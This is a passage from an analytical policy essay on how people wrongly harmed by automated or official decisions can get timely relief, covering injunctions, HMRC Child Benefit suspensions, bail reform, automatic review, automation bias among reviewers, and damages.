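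The time limit also starts when the software's maker learns of the incident, not when the harm begins. People who lose benefits complain to the agency, so the maker may hear nothing for months. The Act will require agencies and companies that use high-risk systems to tell the maker about serious incidents, but this duty, too, starts in December 2027.

Incident reports can still protect other people if they lead the authority to halt a faulty system sooner. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists similar aims for reporting, including detecting risks early and acting quickly. Action may take longer in some cases where a system's maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office supervises many of these systems, and it has up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's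 request.

### Asking a court to halt a decision

If no law automatically suspends a decision, the person affected can ask a court to suspend it. In the United States, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or hours. It usually lasts up to 14 days and can be extended. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get but can last until the case ends. To get either order, the person generally has to show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that the order is in the public interest.

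Irreparable harm is often the difficult part. Courts usually consider lost money repairable, because they can award it later. Someone who has missed $3,200 in benefits may get no order unless she can show that she is about to lose her home or go without medicine. Much the same reasoning let UnitedHealth's patients sue before finishing their appeals. It makes sense to save urgent orders for harm that money can't undo, but the people in the worst position are also the least likely to have a lawyer who can prove that harm in a few days. A judge can also ask the person to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, though judges often waive this for people who can't pay.

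In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the state's home-care tool, which was simpler than modern AI. Bellovin notes that the court found the state had not given proper notice before introducing the tool. The claimants didn't have to prove at that stage that the tool had calculated their hours of care wrongly, which would have taken much longer.

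Courts acted faster still in April 2025, after the US government terminated the official records of thousands of foreign students. Immigration officials had run the names of about 1.3 million students through a federal crime database and found around 6,400 matches. Staff then made rapid decisions based on the matches, without using AI. Many of the students had only a dismissed charge or a minor offence, but without an active record they risked losing their right to study, work or stay in the country.

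A group of students sued in Georgia on 11 April. A week later, a judge ordered the government to restore the records of 133 of them by 22 April, backdated to 31 March. Judges in other states issued dozens of similar orders. On 25 April the government said in court that it would restore the students' records while it wrote a new policy.

As with Britain's A-level grades, many people were harmed at once, and the government lost very little by reversing the decision. Universities also noticed the terminations quickly, and the threat of deportation made the harm clearly irreparable. The correction was still incomplete, because backdating closed the gap in students' legal status but couldn't restore missed wages or bring back those who had already left the country. Within days, the government also wrote a policy giving officials wider grounds for terminating records.

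Two months later, in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited judges' power to issue orders that protect people who haven't sued. Claimants can still bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a judge can temporarily protect the whole group. Without a class action, a judge who finds that a fraud model is probably unlawful may be able to restore only the plaintiff's payments, while the agency keeps using the model to stop other people's.

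## Ways to make correction arrive in time, and what they cost

A court order is a slow and uncertain way to keep someone's benefits going. An agency can often make one unnecessary by checking a second source before it stops the payments. The check adds time to every case, including those where the automated decision was correct, but it can spare people the appeals process.

The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that Eve Craven took her son to New York for five days. About 18 months later, she got a letter saying HMRC had stopped her Child Benefit because it had no record of her return. If she had a job in Britain, HMRC could have used her payroll record to confirm her return before writing to her. HMRC now checks payroll records first. Some of its other new checks cost almost nothing, such as dropping a case if the child was born after the parent's supposed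 absence.

HMRC could have afforded more checking from the start, but it lacked experienced staff. According to the National Audit Office, it expected this scheme and some smaller ones to save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, or about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually asks for at least £3 for each £1, so HMRC could have spent more than four times as much and still met that standard.

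Police have a better reason not to wait, because a dangerous suspect may run away or hurt someone. But a detective can ask a bank or an employer for records without alerting the suspect. In the cases of Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson, months passed before the arrest. Checking first also helps less if the person is already in jail, as can happen under Harris County's rule that a laboratory must confirm a drug test before a felony plea.

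### A ten-day pause or a later refund

Without a second source, the agency has to ask the claimant for proof and decide whether to keep paying her while she finds it. Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 people who each receive $30 a day. The agency could stop paying at once and, after 40 days, repay the people it wrongly flagged, or it could write to everyone and keep paying for 10 days first.

Suppose 80% of the people who are entitled to the money can prove it within 10 days and so never lose a payment. Each day without money costs an entitled person $15 that the refund won't cover, such as late fees and interest on a loan. People who aren't entitled keep the extra $300, and the agency never gets it back. Staff read the same evidence either way, so their time doesn't affect the comparison. If e is the share of flagged people who are entitled, the pause is better when

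e × 0.8 × 40 × $15 > (1 − e) × 10 × $30

which is true when e is above 38%. The last three error rates in the table come from HMRC's Child Benefit checks, but the dollar amounts are invented.

| Flagged people who are entitled | Harm the pause prevents | Money it gives to ineligible people | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (a fairly accurate model) | $24,000 | $285,000 | Refund |
| 39% (HMRC's pilot) | $187,200 | $183,000 | Almost equal |
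| 61% (the 2025 expansion) | $292,800 | $117,000 | Pause |
| 90% (Northern Ireland) | $432,000 | $30,000 | Pause |

The first row shows why some people object to pauses. The agency would give away $285,000 to prevent $24,000 of harm, and taxpayers would be right to complain.

The break-even point depends heavily on how fast the agency corrects its mistakes. If refunds took five days instead of 40, stopping at once would be better unless more than 83% of the flagged people were entitled. If one in 50 entitled people lost their home during a 40-day wait, and each loss did $20,000 of harm, the break-even point would fall from 38% to 27%. If instead the agency could recover half of what it overpaid, the break-even point would fall from 38% to 24%.

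A pause is a bad idea if someone can take far more than ten days' income in that time. A bank that suspects thieves have taken over an account should freeze it immediately and then check quickly, because the thieves could empty it in minutes.

HMRC now gives people a month's notice, which is a longer pause of this kind. If they don't reply, HMRC expects to suspend their payments, in most cases for up to five weeks, before it makes a final decision. There is little evidence yet on how much this helps, partly because HMRC's figures measure fraud much better than they measure claimants' experience.

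### Bail reform and guilty pleas

Bail reform is better evidence on interim protection. In 2017 a federal court ordered Harris County to release most people charged with misdemeanours even if they couldn't pay bail, and a 2019 settlement made the change permanent. Most of these defendants now go home on a promise to pay a small sum if they miss court. This reduces the harm from waiting, w, but doesn't make the courts faster.

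*The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform* (Heaton, 2022) measured the reform's effects, using the county's felony courts as a comparison. Heaton, who had also worked on the earlier study of detention in the county, told Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funds research on bail, that little had changed in those courts. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, gives the results, which cover 517,000 cases from 2015 to May 2022. Releases within 24 hours rose by 13%, while guilty pleas and convictions each fell by 15%. New prosecutions over the three years after an arrest fell by 6%, so there was no sign that the reform had increased crime.

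The fall in guilty pleas is surprisingly large. In the earlier study, detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty. Even if the reform had released an extra 13 of every 100 defendants, an effect of that size would have reduced guilty pleas by only about 3%. Some people probably got out sooner, though not within 24 hours, and prosecutors may have had less to offer defendants who were already at home.

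Lawyers may explain some of the rest. Public defenders have represented misdemeanour defendants at their bail hearings since 2017, and the Harris County Public Defender's Office says in *On the U.S. District Court Decision* (2026) that they now represent everyone who appears. Because both changes came at about the same time, their effects are hard to separate in the study. An experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tested the effect of lawyers alone. Anwar, Bushway and Engberg found that having a public defender at the first hearing led to less cash bail and less detention, with no increase in missed court dates. But arrests for theft rose for a short time, which meant harm to the shops and people who lost property.

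These findings mostly concern minor charges and may not hold for violent felonies. Illinois went further and abolished cash bail for all charges in 2023. The Daily Herald reports that a Loyola University Chicago study found no increase in crime or missed court dates in the first year, though one of its directors said the findings weren't final. The change may have reduced the number of people in jail only briefly. Cook County's jail population fell by about 14% and then rose above its earlier level, according to The Chicago Reporter. Judges may be detaining more people, but more arrests or slower trials could also explain the rise.

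In October 2026 a federal court upheld the reform in Harris County, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*.

### Review that nobody has to request

Most patients who are refused nursing care never appeal, so faster appeals wouldn't help them. One remedy is to send refusals to an outside reviewer automatically, so that patients don't have to file an appeal.

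When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. KFF points out that private Medicaid plans and Affordable Care Act marketplace plans have no such rule. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in private Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans.

The threat of outside review may make insurers check their own refusals more carefully, as the inspector general has suggested. Consistent with this, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, where outside review is automatic, but only 54% in its marketplace plans. UnitedHealth, however, reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic review. The plans also have different patients and cover different treatments, so automatic review probably explains only some of the gap. It also doesn't help patients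 who never make the first appeal.

Sending every refusal to an outside reviewer would help those patients too, but it would be expensive. For skilled nursing, reviewers would have to decide about 120 cases for every 1,000 requests, instead of 22. Without more staff, the queue would soon be too long for anyone to get an answer in time. Insurers can reduce the work by making fewer decisions. Some already exempt doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, for example at least 90% of the time. But an exempt doctor might start ordering care that patients don't need.

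#### Four minutes for each case

Courts in Los Angeles already review cases without waiting for an appeal. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Only 6% of people sued over debts there respond, so court staff have to check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that staff spend about four minutes on each case.

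Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. In 4%, the papers had a fatal defect that should have stopped the judgment, such as the company having sued too late. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had fatal defects. This is a human process, but it shows that a review can cover every case and still be close to a formality.

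The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year. At four minutes each, that is 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. Ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, which is still a small amount of work for a court of that size.

But careful reviewers also make mistakes. In an experiment, Worledge and colleagues gave law students up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students had an AI assistant that checked each requirement and highlighted the relevant lines in the file. Students without it rejected 73% of the cases with fatal defects, but they also wrongly rejected 18% of the valid ones. If 4% of 30,000 requests have fatal defects, reviewers like these would stop about 880 bad judgments a year and wrongly block about 5,200 good ones. With the assistant, they would stop about 980 and wrongly block about 2,600. These numbers are rough, because the experiment included only 11 reviews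 of cases with fatal defects and a judge would catch some of the wrongly blocked requests. Still, the remaining errors would harm creditors with valid claims.

### How well hurried reviewers catch mistakes

The students with the assistant caught most of its errors and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They could check a date against a highlighted line in seconds. People do much worse when they can't easily check the machine's answer.

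*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with made-up ratings attributed to an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they got 46% right, and inexperienced radiologists got 20%. The experiment measures how much radiologists trust a machine, not how good any real product is.

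Training people to evaluate AI answers doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower overall than the others. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, scores on the cases with bad advice fell by about 28 points on average.

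*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, which neither of the earlier experiments did. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. Half of the images had a time limit. The advice improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Such switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI.

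An appeals officer is in a somewhat better position than a radiologist to catch mistakes, because the claimant can point them out. But if officers who see the software's answer catch only 20–46% of its mistakes, 54 to 80 of every 100 wrongly refused claimants would still be refused after the review.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists some precautions. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Someone else can then audit a sample of the agreements. These steps take time. If an officer spends 15 minutes on a file instead of five, she gets through a third as many, and other claimants wait longer. It makes sense to save the slowest review for decisions that could take away someone's home or liberty.

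Hurried reviewers can also be too generous. The National Audit Office thinks HMRC probably made it easier to qualify for Child Benefit by letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. In the pilot, 54% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible, compared with 38% in the expansion. At the pilot's rate, about 3,800 more people would have lost the benefit. Some of that difference probably comes from the older flight data, which produced more false matches, but HMRC may well be paying some people who have left the country.

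### Missed deadlines and lost appeals

Under a stricter kind of deadline, the person wins the case if the organisation doesn't answer in time. This limits how long the person waits and makes the organisation bear the consequences of its own delay.

Germany has a rule like this for public health insurance. If an insurer doesn't decide on a treatment within three weeks, or five if it needs a medical opinion, and gives no good reason for the delay, the treatment counts as approved. In 2020 the Federal Social Court narrowed the rule. Patients can still buy the treatment and claim the money back, but they can't make the insurer provide it, so the rule now helps least those who can't afford to pay first.

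Under automatic approval, insurers sometimes pay for treatments that don't work. An overworked insurer can also meet the deadline by refusing every request it hasn't read by the last day. The patient then gets an answer on time, but a worse one than she might have got a week later. Automatic approval is therefore safer if someone also checks a sample of the refusals that insurers issue just before the deadline.

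Another remedy is to lower L, the loss from a failed challenge. Suppose a claimant keeps her $800 a month during a four-month appeal but has to repay it if she loses. If she has a 30% chance of losing, her expected debt is $960, which could easily put her off appealing. If the agency waives the debt, she can appeal safely, but so can someone with a 5% chance of winning who wants four more months of payments. Such appeals cost taxpayers money and make the queue longer for everyone.

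American disability claimants who lose an appeal can ask the agency to waive repayment if they appealed in good faith. This is a sensible compromise, but a claimant has to decide whether to keep receiving payments during the appeal before she knows if the agency will agree. Windsor and Maidenhead's parking trial let drivers who lost keep part of their discount, which has the advantage that people know the terms in advance.

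### Stopping a faulty system and reopening its cases

These remedies still deal with one person at a time. If a program is making the same mistake in thousands of files, stopping it protects everyone whose file it hasn't processed yet.

HMRC could have halted its Child Benefit checks sooner with a simple rule. In the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible. Suppose staff had fully checked a random 100 suspensions each week and halted the scheme if more than 50 were wrong. If the error rate had stayed at 39%, this rule would have caused a false alarm about once in two years. At the error rate of about 60% in the expanded scheme, staff would have had a 97% chance of halting it after the first sample.

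The sample has to be random rather than drawn from appeals. If a rule halts a system when too many people win their appeals, the appeals office has a reason to turn people down. Appeals can also come too late or not at all, as in Michigan. Ideally, an outside auditor would do the counting.

Stopping also costs money. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and now puts the savings from the first expansion at £60 million. Part of the shortfall comes from opening fewer enquiries, though HMRC expects to make up most of it later. It restarted with 50 new cases a week, soon raised that to 100, and had a separate team check all of the work. Restarting gradually limits the damage if the fault is still there.

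Stopping a system doesn't help people it has already harmed, and many of them won't ask for help. When HMRC brought back its payroll check, it automatically restored payments to 5,327 people without requiring them to fill in a form. That is about 100 times the number who received compensation, which required them to show financial loss or distress.

People who get help this way can also be left out of the statistics. A National Audit Office press release says that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants. The full report gives a total of 14,156, so the lower figure seems to exclude those cleared by the payroll check.

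Reopening old cases takes staff away from new ones, so an agency should start with people who are still losing money or are in jail. It may also find that it overpaid some people. Someone who never asked for a review would be understandably upset to receive a bill, so the agency could promise to use the review only in people's favour.

### Why a late correction can still matter

In 2016 police in Harris County arrested Maranda ODonnell for driving with an invalid licence, and she spent days in jail because she couldn't pay bail. She sued, but the court's first order came in April 2017, about a year too late to help her. However, the county's police make roughly 50,000 misdemeanour arrests a year, so most of the people the order protects were arrested after it was issued.

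A late ruling protects other people only if it changes the rule for them too. Australia's tribunal rejected Robodebt's method 424 times without stopping it, because each ruling covered only one person. A ruling that applies widely can be worth far more than what the plaintiff wins, which is a good reason to let people finish a case even after their own loss has become permanent.

The plaintiff may also have more to gain than it seems. A court took 975 days to remove Harold Monroe's drug conviction, and by then he had long since served his sentence. But a criminal record can keep someone out of work for decades, so a man whose record is cleared at 33 may have more than 30 working years left in which employers won't find it.

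A threat of damages can prevent mistakes too. Suppose a company screens tenants for landlords, and a $50 check of each file would prevent one wrong rejection in every 50 files. If each wrong rejection does $5,000 of harm, the check prevents an average of $100 of harm per file, which is more than it costs. A company that had to pay for all of the harm would run the check even if no regulator required it. Unlike a mandatory pause, the threat of damages leaves the company free to find a cheaper method.

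### When damages are enough

That argument works only if victims claim compensation. If one in ten of the rejected tenants sues and wins, the company saves $10 per case by checking, so it won't spend the $50. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have argued that courts should correct for this by multiplying the damages. Here each successful tenant would get $50,000, ten times her loss. That would restore the company's reason to check, but the nine in ten tenants who never sued would still get nothing.

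HMRC's compensation shows how weak the incentive can be. HMRC paid £3,200 in total, or about 23p for each eligible person whose payments it had stopped. It fixed its process anyway, but much more because of newspapers and Parliament than because of the cost of compensation.

Damages also need to reflect the harm, which is easy with a wrongful bank fee and nearly impossible with years in jail. Kalief Browder spent three years in jail in New York without a trial, according to Brookings' *To reduce wrongful convictions, reform the bail system*. Police had accused him of stealing a backpack, and he refused a plea deal that could have freed him. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. He killed himself in 2015, and the city settled his family's lawsuit for $3.3 million in 2019. A payment that large may make officials more careful, but no sum could have compensated him.

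Very large awards can make organisations too careful. An insurer that has to pay for wrong refusals but not for wrong approvals will start to approve care that does no good, and its members will pay for that care through higher premiums.

Paying damages later is enough when, for example, a bank's software wrongly charges 100,000 customers a $30 fee. The loss is easy to calculate, and the bank has the money to repay it. If a regulator makes the bank refund everyone automatically, with interest, nobody has to file a claim. Most customers would lose little by waiting a month, and suspending every fee until someone had reviewed it would cost more than it was worth.

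The result would be different if a small company had made the mistake. A start-up with $2 million in assets can't pay for $20 million of harm, so it has little reason to prevent harm beyond the first $2 million. Requiring it to buy insurance would help, provided the insurer charges careless companies more. A government can always pay, but the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who chose the system may have left years before the government has to pay.
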